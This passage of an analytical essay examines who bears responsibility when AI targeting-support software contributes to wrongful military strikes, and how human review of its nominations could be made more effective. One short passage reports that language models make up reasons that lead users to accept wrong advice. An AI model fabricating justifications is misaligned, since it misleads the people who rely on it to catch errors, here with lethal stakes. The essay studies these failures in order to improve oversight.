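These replies work better for decision support than for the weapons Sparrow had in mind, because with decision support a human approves each strike and other people set the threshold and the pace. Someone could usually have known enough to prevent the harm, or could have found out. But the replies locate responsibility partly by shifting it to an earlier and lesser wrong. A commander who failed to ask for an error rate is blameworthy, but far less so than one who killed a family on purpose. Surviving relatives may feel that a responsibility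 gap remains, and under criminal law it largely does.

### The nearest human

Blame can also fall on someone who doesn't deserve it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares that person to the crumple zone that protects a car's driver, except that here the technical system is protected at the expense of the nearest human. One of its examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after ice blocked its speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots stalled the aircraft, but automation had left them with little practice at flying it by hand at that altitude.

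A later case shows how this can work in court. In 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a woman who was wheeling a bicycle across a road in Arizona. Uber had not designed the software to handle pedestrians outside a crossing, and the safety driver had been watching a video on her phone. Prosecutors decided Uber wasn't criminally liable but charged the driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She behaved badly, but the company had given her the dull job of watching a machine that seldom needed her to intervene.

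The military cases do not fit Elish's idea very well. Central Command found no negligence by the Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado, and the Pentagon cleared the captain and crew of the Vincennes. After American forces hit a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, the military disciplined 16 people but brought no criminal charges, reasoning that nobody had intended to hit a hospital. It punished nobody for the Kabul strike in 2021. On this record, a military approver is more likely to escape serious punishment than to become a scapegoat, at least in the United States. That could change if a command needed to protect a software programme it depended on.

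People may also stop feeling responsible, whatever an inquiry later decides. Batya Friedman and Peter Kahn argued in *Human Agency and Responsible Computing* (1992) that computers can't be moral agents, because they have no intentions of their own, but that some designs make people forget this. A system can reduce its users to carrying out mechanical steps, so they no longer feel they are deciding anything. Or it can imitate a person so well that users treat it as the decision-maker.

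Friedman and Kahn's main example was APACHE, an advisory program that helped doctors judge when to withdraw life support from patients in intensive care. They warned that as staff came to trust the program, following its recommendations could become routine, and doctors would find it harder to go against them. The program could then end up making the decision in practice, even though nobody had changed the software or the rules.

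This argument is about people's feelings of responsibility, and a doctor who no longer feels responsible may still be. But it does make the crumple zone crueller. The software and the routine could lead an approver to believe for months that they are only confirming a result, and an inquiry could then find that the decision had been theirs all along.

### One wrong strike

An invented case makes the law's answers easier to compare. A country that belongs to both Additional Protocol I and the International Criminal Court is fighting a neighbour. Its targeting software flags a shop as a weapons store with a score of 0.62. A week earlier, the commander had lowered the threshold from 0.8 to 0.6 to get more nominations, after staff warned that about one in five of the additional ones would be wrong. Nobody told the captain who reviews the shop about the change. She approves it in 40 seconds without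 opening the film, which shows customers going in and out. The developer's tests had shown that the software confuses delivery vans with munitions trucks. The strike kills nine civilians.

The strike was almost certainly unlawful. The captain could have watched the film, so she didn't do everything feasible to verify the target.

However, she probably didn't commit a war crime under the International Criminal Court's statute. The relevant crime requires intentionally directing an attack at civilians or civilian objects, and she believed the shop was a weapons store. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent, and the article doesn't require the mistake to be reasonable.

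Some courts have used a lower standard. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia convicted the Bosnian Serb general Stanislav Galić over the siege of Sarajevo, and held that attacking civilians "wilfully" includes attacking them recklessly, but not negligently. Recklessness means knowing of a serious risk and going ahead anyway. The captain didn't know how unreliable the new nominations were. Her automation bias would help her defence, because the more she trusted the software, the less aware she was of the risk.

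Her own country's military law could still punish her for neglecting her duty. That would be fair if she had time to open the film and chose not to. If the link was broken, or she had 79 other targets to approve that hour, punishing her would come closer to what Elish calls a moral crumple zone, where a person takes the blame for the failure of a system she had little control over. If she had watched the film, recognised a shop and approved the target anyway, she would have the intent that the war crime requires.

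### The commander who lowered the threshold

The commander knew more. Suppose the lower threshold added 50 nominations and the approvers passed them all. On average ten would be wrong, and the chance that none of them was is

0.8⁵⁰ ≈ 0.000014, or about 1 in 70,000

So the commander could be practically certain that his decision would lead to attacks on civilians, even though each individual strike was 80 per cent likely to be right. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, a person intends a consequence if they know it will occur in the ordinary course of events. A prosecutor could argue that the commander knew this about the attacks on civilians.

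A court would probably reject this argument because it would cover too many commanders. A commander who orders 5,000 carefully checked strikes with a 1 per cent error rate should expect about 50 mistakes, and can be just as certain that some civilians will die. If that certainty were enough for guilt, hardly anyone could lawfully run a large air campaign. The commander who lowered the threshold is worse because he could easily have avoided most of the errors, by keeping the old threshold or by ordering a longer check of the added names. That fits the description of recklessness, which the Yugoslavia tribunal's standard might cover, but judges at the International Criminal Court have read their statute as generally excluding recklessness.

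Command responsibility doesn't fit this case. Under Article 28 of the statute, a military commander is guilty if his forces commit crimes that he knew or should have known about and he fails to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The captain committed no such crime and software can't commit one, so the commander isn't liable under this rule. He would be if he had learned that approvers were knowingly approving civilian buildings as targets and had done nothing.

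The 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade ended much as this reasoning suggests. American aircraft hit the embassy that May and killed three people. The CIA had used a poor method to locate the intended target, a Yugoslav supply agency, and the databases that reviewers checked still showed the embassy at its old site. The committee that reviewed NATO's campaign thought the aircrew bore no responsibility, because others had given them the wrong target. It also thought it inappropriate to hold senior leaders criminally responsible, because another agency had given them wrong information.

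That reasoning excuses only the people at the two ends of the chain. Those in the middle included the analyst who found the address and the reviewers who relied on the same databases. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded others. With AI, software may do more of the work in the middle, and although an agency can replace software, it cannot reprimand it.

### The developer

The engineers are even harder to hold criminally liable. Helping someone commit a war crime is itself a crime, but here there may be no war crime to assist. Under the International Criminal Court's statute, an accomplice must usually also act for the purpose of making the crime easier to commit, and an engineer who sells targeting software normally wants it to find real targets.

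The families could try to sue the company, but in the United States they would probably lose. Relatives of the passengers on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the government and the makers of AEGIS, and in *Koohi v. United States* (1992) a federal appeals court dismissed both claims because the case arose from combat.

American law gives military contractors a strong defence even outside combat. Under *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a company generally isn't liable for a defective design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the company warned of dangers it knew about and the government didn't. A developer who hid the van problem would fail the last condition and lose this defence, while one who mentioned it on page 212 of a manual might keep it. Disclosing the problem there is morally not much better than hiding it if the company knew that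 approvers only ever saw the score.

The developer's position changes if its employees work in the targeting cell, adjusting thresholds or writing the rules that rank the targets. They may then be helping to plan attacks, and it would be hard to justify applying Article 57 to a major who does this work but not to a contractor who does the same.

### The state

The law is clearest about the state's responsibility. Under Article 91 of Additional Protocol I, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do, and must pay compensation for violations if the case demands it. Nobody has to prove that the captain or the commander intended anything, and the state is still responsible if they disobeyed their instructions. It is responsible for the strike on the shop because its forces failed to take a feasible precaution.

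Suppose instead that the captain had watched the film, compared the shop with recent maps and asked a second analyst, and that all three checks had wrongly indicated a weapons store. Lawyers disagree about whether an attacker who makes an honest and reasonable mistake has broken the law. If the attacker has not, the state owes the families nothing, even though their loss is the same.

Even where the state is clearly responsible, families can seldom enforce a claim, because international claims usually belong to their government. Payments tend to come from negotiation. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of the Iranians killed on Flight 655, without admitting liability. It paid $28 million for the Belgrade embassy building and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead.

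Rebecca Crootof has proposed making states pay for "war torts", serious violations by their autonomous weapons, without requiring proof that any individual committed a crime. The idea would also suit decision support, because it doesn't require proving that the captain, the commander or an engineer had a guilty mind. It could also make states more careful beforehand. If each wrongful death cost a country a million dollars, the ten wrong nominations that the lower threshold was expected to add would cost $90 million at nine deaths each. Its finance ministry might then ask for the error rate. But a rich country that thinks it is winning might pay without changing its behaviour.

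## What makes human review more effective?

The best-tested way to improve human review is to require people to think about a case before they can accept the machine's advice. In one experiment, this cut the rate at which people followed wrong advice from 64 to 48 per cent, a real gain, though most of the errors remained. Showing people explanations or confidence scores has a weaker record. Nearly all the evidence comes from civilians doing short tasks, so an armed force would have to test each measure on its own approvers.

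### Judging before seeing the advice

An approver who writes down what a building looks like before seeing the software's label can compare the two. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this approach and two related ones on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate from a list of about ten, and chose a substitute. A simulated AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the questions.

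Some participants saw the advice and an explanation immediately. Others had to give their own answer before seeing it, wait 30 seconds for it, or click a button to get it. Buçinca and colleagues call the last three designs cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick agreement.

| | Advice at once | Forcing designs | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | 64% | 48% | – |
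| Picked the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 8% | 27% | 49% |
| Picked the right ingredient, all questions | 56% | 57% | 42% |

The forcing designs more than tripled the share of right answers when the AI was wrong, though people with no AI did better still on those questions. Overall scores hardly differed, so people using these designs must have done worse when the AI was right. The averages imply that they got roughly 67 per cent of those questions right, compared with 72 per cent for people who saw the advice at once. The designs may still suit targeting, where wrongly approving a strike can kill a family, while wrongly rejecting one often only delays the destruction of a depot.

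The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first is better than waiting. People also gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most. An armed force that chose its software based on users' ratings could easily pick a less effective design.

The approach can fail altogether. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on manipulative chatbots, three forcing measures didn't reduce bias among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Perhaps these participants had little to base their own judgment on, since nobody can see whether a patient will become violent the way they can see what is in a picture of a meal. A reviewer deciding whether a man in Gaza is a militant may be in the same position.

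To judge first, approvers also need the original evidence, which many of them don't get, and the time to look at it.

### Explanations and sources

Designers include explanations in the hope of showing approvers when the software has reasoned badly, but explanations can also make people more likely to accept wrong advice. Buçinca and colleagues argue that people seldom study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the system is competent. Language models add to the danger when they make up reasons, and Probasco and colleagues cite research in which such reasons led people to accept more errors.

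*AI Watchdog* cites five studies with 731 participants in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the advice took less effort than doing the task alone. This is a useful rule for designing a target folder. If the folder says that activity at a site is "consistent with munitions storage", a link to the ten seconds of film that show men unloading crates lets the approver check the claim quickly. Without the link, the approver would have to find the film and repeat the analysis.

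The same rule is a reason to show approvers the sources themselves, with their dates. If an approver had seen the building's entry, dated ten years earlier, next to a current public map, they could have caught the mistake in Minab in a few seconds. One obstacle is that some approvers aren't cleared to see the original intelligence.

An explanation can also leave part of the work to the user. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* reports that partial explanations reduced people's reliance on wrong suggestions in two studies, one in which 264 people looked for the shortest path through a graph and another in which 210 people corrected short texts. Schneier on Security notes that explanations reduced soldiers' aversion to the AI in the Israeli targeting study. That is an improvement only if the AI's nominations deserved more trust.

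### Confidence scores

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found that neither confidence scores nor explanations made a significant difference to how well people and AI did together. In principle, though, confidence scores could help an approver decide how closely to check each option, with one scored 0.62 getting more scrutiny than one scored 0.97.

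A score helps only if it is accurate in the setting where the approver uses it, and it may become inaccurate when the surroundings change, as in the town with the night market. Displaying a score takes little effort, but keeping it accurate requires finding out afterwards what each target really was.

Scores also affect where people look. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* warns that risk scores, heatmaps and priority flags can influence doctors in ways that the usual accuracy figures don't capture. Approvers with little time will sensibly spend it on results with low confidence scores. But software that has only an old record of a school may label it a naval building with a high confidence score, and approvers would then give that mistake the least attention.

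### Training on failures

People who have seen a system fail should know what to look for. Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official who has studied automation bias, told Defense One (2026) that the West Point results suggest training against it could be effective. This is a reasonable hope, but the study didn't test it because it didn't compare trained cadets with untrained ones.

Evidence from medicine gives some reason to doubt how well training works. Buçinca and colleagues cite studies of diagnosis in which measures used at the moment of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias did. AI-Rx, a healthcare newsletter and therefore a weak source, reports that trained physicians still show substantial automation bias.

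Telling users about a weakness does not train them to handle it. Kahn and colleagues describe how Tesla recalled two million cars in 2023 because its driver-assistance feature did too little to prevent misuse. The remedy was a software update with more alerts and a written summary that drivers could ignore. The American road-safety regulator opened a new investigation four months later.

Military training could go further. *Bias Vs. Bots* proposes an exercise, Operation Broken Signal, in which officers have to lead while an adversary distorts their information. Such an exercise takes officers away from other work, and its lessons can become outdated quickly because new software may fail in new ways.

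### Arguing against the nomination

A more demanding measure is to require the approver to argue against the recommendation. For example, the approver could ask what the footage would show if the target were a shop, and which source would have to be wrong for the recommendation to be wrong.

An experiment with 156 participants, run for a dissertation on military cyber-intelligence, compared three measures with a control group: adversarial questioning, generating alternative scenarios, and using aids for reasoning about probability. Adversarial questioning worked best, raising the accuracy of decisions by 13 percentage points over the control group. It helped most when the evidence was ambiguous.

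The improvement was 1.3 standard deviations, which is remarkably large. If participants were divided equally, each group had only 39 people, so someone should repeat the experiment before an armed force relies on the result. Higher accuracy also doesn't by itself show that participants caught more wrong advice, since they could have accepted more correct advice instead.

The questions take time, and answering them can become a formality. An officer who has to answer the same five questions for 80 targets an hour will soon start pasting in the same answers for each target.

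### A second reviewer

Two reviewers who each independently catch 70 per cent of errors would together catch 91 per cent. But reviewers who read the same file aren't independent. Suppose 30 per cent of errors leave no trace in the file, and each reviewer independently catches 80 per cent of the rest. One reviewer would then catch 56 per cent of all errors, two would catch 67 per cent, and no number of reviewers could catch more than 70 per cent.

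This may partly explain why adding people has often disappointed. Skitka's pairs made as many errors as individuals did, and on the Vincennes three people supported the false report that the airliner was descending. A second reviewer is more useful if they can't see the first one's verdict and have a different source to check.

That source could be another program. The cyber-intelligence dissertation also reports 50 exercises in which one team tried to deceive another. Analysts alone detected 46 per cent of the attacks, AI alone 39 per cent, and the two together 71 per cent. If each had detected attacks independently, the combined figure would have been

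1 − (0.54 × 0.61) = 67 per cent

so the pair did about as well as two independent checkers.

Using two reviewers doubles the staff needed and will lead to more mistaken refusals. If either reviewer can stop a strike, and each independently rejects 5 per cent of the good nominations, the pair will reject nearly 10 per cent of them.

### Minimum review times

A rule that nobody may approve a target in under five minutes would prevent 20-second approvals, but it wouldn't make anyone look at the film. The closest evidence on enforced waits comes from the meal experiment, where participants could still see the picture and work out an answer during the 30-second wait. An approver who has only the software's summary would have much less to do while waiting.

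With a five-minute minimum per nomination, one person would need six hours and 40 minutes to review 80 nominations. A command in a hurry might let approvers open ten files at once and run their timers simultaneously, which would satisfy the rule without adding any review. A limit on how many targets one person may approve in a shift would be harder to evade.

### Labels on AI-produced intelligence

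The officers who prepared to board the Chinese ship apparently didn't know that a chatbot had identified its cargo. Labeling the identification as AI-generated would have let them apply whatever caution they had about chatbots.

Some evidence suggests that the wording of an AI's error rate affects how well people review its recommendations. Vicente and Matute, in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, ran three experiments set in medicine. In the first, they told people the AI's error rate, expressed either as its accuracy or as its risk of error. Emphasising the risk did more to protect people's decisions. Labelling an AI "wrong one time in ten" may therefore work better than labelling it "90 per cent accurate".

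Labels can also make people ignore good advice. Dobos and colleagues suspected this had happened with some of the Australian cadets they warned. And once analysts use AI for most of their reports, readers will learn almost nothing from the label "AI-assisted". A label should describe what the software did and what a person checked, such as "A chatbot identified the cargo. Nobody has compared this with the manifest." The label also has to stay with the report when someone condenses it into two sentences for a commander.

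### Counting the errors people catch

A command can't tell from its approval rate whether any of these measures works, because careful and careless approvers may reject about the same number of nominations.

The way to distinguish them is to give approvers nominations that the examiners know to be wrong:

catch rate = planted errors rejected / planted errors shown

Examiners would write realistic files with known mistakes, such as an outdated map or a phone now used by someone else. A careful reviewer must be able to find each mistake in the file or in something it links to, or the test will measure only luck. The examiners would also need to include correct nominations, because an approver who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The score would be the percentage of flawed nominations the approver rejects minus the percentage of correct ones the approver rejects. An approver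 who rejected one nomination in ten at random would score 10 − 10 = 0 on average, and a perfect one would score 100.

Small tests are unreliable. An approver who catches 14 of 20 planted errors has a catch rate of 70 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 48 to 85 per cent. A unit that catches 140 of 200 has the same catch rate, but its interval is narrower, from about 63 to 76 per cent. So it makes more sense to test units, displays and shift lengths than to grade individual approvers on 20 files each.

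People also look harder when they expect a test, so airports add images of fake weapons to X-rays of real bags, and screeners never know which ones are tests. An armed force can't safely do the same in a live targeting system, because someone might bomb the planted target. It could instead test analysts on a copy of the system that is not connected to any weapon, over whole shifts in which errors are as rare as in real use. Removing the boxes that the software draws around some vehicles would test for omission errors by showing how many of those vehicles analysts find without help.

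A command could repeat the test after each software update, which would give it the joint measure of person and software that Hood recommends.

### What a shortlist should contain

Planted errors test whether approvers can reject a bad option. Whether they have a good one to choose depends on the list. For a commander whose software has cut 200 sites to three, the screen could show:

- how many sites the software dropped, which rule removed them, and a way to open them
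- the evidence against each remaining site, or a note that nobody has looked for any
- the date and origin of each source, so that two reports drawn from one map don't seem to confirm each other
- the expected harm to civilians, next to the time to strike
- the options of watching for longer and of not striking, with the risks of each.

Nobody will read all 197 discarded files, but a commander or a separate team could read ten chosen at random. If one in ten of the discarded sites was better than those on the list, a sample of ten would include at least one of them about 65 per cent of the time. Finding one should be enough to prompt questions about the rule.

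The note about evidence against a site matters because an empty box could mean either that analysts searched and found nothing or that nobody searched. If the program that nominated the site also writes the objections, they may be weak, so a person or a program with other sources should write them.

Refusing a strike has to be as easy as approving one. AI-Rx suggests that doctors document their reasons when they override high-risk recommendations. In targeting, requiring a form only for refusals would encourage people to approve. It would be better to ask for a sentence of explanation either way, and to let a nomination lapse if nobody approves it by a deadline. But the screen must also show the possible consequences of a refusal, since a launcher left alone may fire that night.

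These suggestions are based on the failures described earlier, not on trials, and a screen showing all of these items could overwhelm a tired officer. Tests that measure how often reviewers catch errors could show which items help.

### Worse than the machine alone

On average, a person and an AI working together do worse than whichever of the two does better alone, although most of these remedies assume that adding a person improves the result. In a 2024 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues put this difference at g = −0.23, where g is the difference in average performance divided by the standard deviation. People with AI still did better than people without it (g = 0.64).

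The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. The combination beat both when people were better (g = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues describe one set of experiments in which people spotted fake hotel reviews 55 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. For pictures of birds, the figures were 81, 73 and 90 per cent. People who know a subject well seem better at telling when to overrule the AI.

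Later work has not settled whether the loss is shrinking. *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out that the 2024 analysis found no overall gain or loss in the studies from 2022 and 2023 alone. But *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) examined 420 papers on generative AI and again found a loss (g = −0.35), based on the 171 results that included a test of the AI alone. AI agents searched for papers and extracted the data for this update, with only small human audits, so some of its numbers may be wrong.

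Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, think the experiments understate people's ability. Only 10 of the 74 studies behind the 2024 analysis included conditions in which participants learned the right answer after each case. Explanations were associated with better joint performance when people got this feedback (g = 0.3) and worse performance when they didn't (g = −0.31). The first estimate is uncertain (interval −0.18 to 0.48), and no study deliberately varied the feedback. The findings are still a good reason to train approvers on past cases with known outcomes, since war seldom provides feedback that quickly.

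These experiments suggest giving people and software different jobs. Software could compare coordinates with maps, for instance, while a person judges whether the expected harm is excessive. In *AutoAnalysis*, studies that divided the work had better results, though Vaccaro and colleagues call this finding exploratory. The experiments don't show that armed forces should remove the approver, because an average score can count a missed depot and a bombed school as one error each, and the law requires judgments that the experiments don't measure.

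### CSET's recommendations

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, has published several sets of recommendations. Kahn and colleagues want standards for what users must understand, consistent design when software changes, and regular reviews of the policies that govern its use. Probasco and colleagues address commanders who use decision-support systems, and recommend that they:

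- set criteria for when and where forces may use a system, and withdraw it if conditions change
- train operators, with examinations for those involved in lethal operations
- certify units repeatedly, using records of how the system performs
- appoint a "responsible AI officer" in each unit, similar to a safety officer
- record errors and harms in a central repository, and publish some of the reports.

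These proposals are sensible, but their value depends on what the examinations contain. The Army also certified its Patriot crews, but largely on set drills. Requiring a minimum catch rate would make certification much more informative. The responsible AI officer may also struggle to slow down the commander they work for, so it helps that Probasco and colleagues want the officer to report incidents to a higher authority.

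### Slow down, decide earlier, or let AI check AI

Most of these measures take time, and people disagree about whether armed forces have enough of it. Probasco and colleagues think the speed and number of decisions should depend on the risks and on the quality of the process. Their position is strong when the attacker chooses the date, as in Minab, but much weaker when missiles are on their way.

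Officials can also exercise judgment before a system is in use. CSET's *Reducing the Risks of Artificial Intelligence for Military Decision Advantage* recommends involving senior decision-makers in developing and testing the systems they will rely on. That would give them weeks to consider a system's thresholds, rather than seconds to consider a target. But they can't foresee every circumstance. In a hypothetical case from War on the Rocks, an army could lawfully kill a commander who is about to move, but the commander is secretly discussing a ceasefire, which a rule written months earlier could not have taken into account.

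War on the Rocks argues that no military can keep its present form of review while working at machine speed. It recommends that governments agree now on which judgments must stay human, and that they use AI to test the recommendations of other AI. Palantir has already added checks of this kind to Maven.

In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 nominations are wrong, and such a checker flags 70 of them, along with 45 of the 900 right ones. People then spend ten minutes on each of the 115 flagged nominations, which takes 19 hours, and stop 56 of the 70 wrong ones, or 80 per cent. Someone equally good at spotting errors who spent ten minutes on every nomination would stop 80 wrong ones, but would need 167 hours.

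The checker is well worth using if staff use some of the 148 hours it saves them to review the 885 nominations it didn't flag, 30 of which are wrong. They could instead use those hours to produce a longer target list, as apparently happened with the time Maven saved before the strike on Minab.
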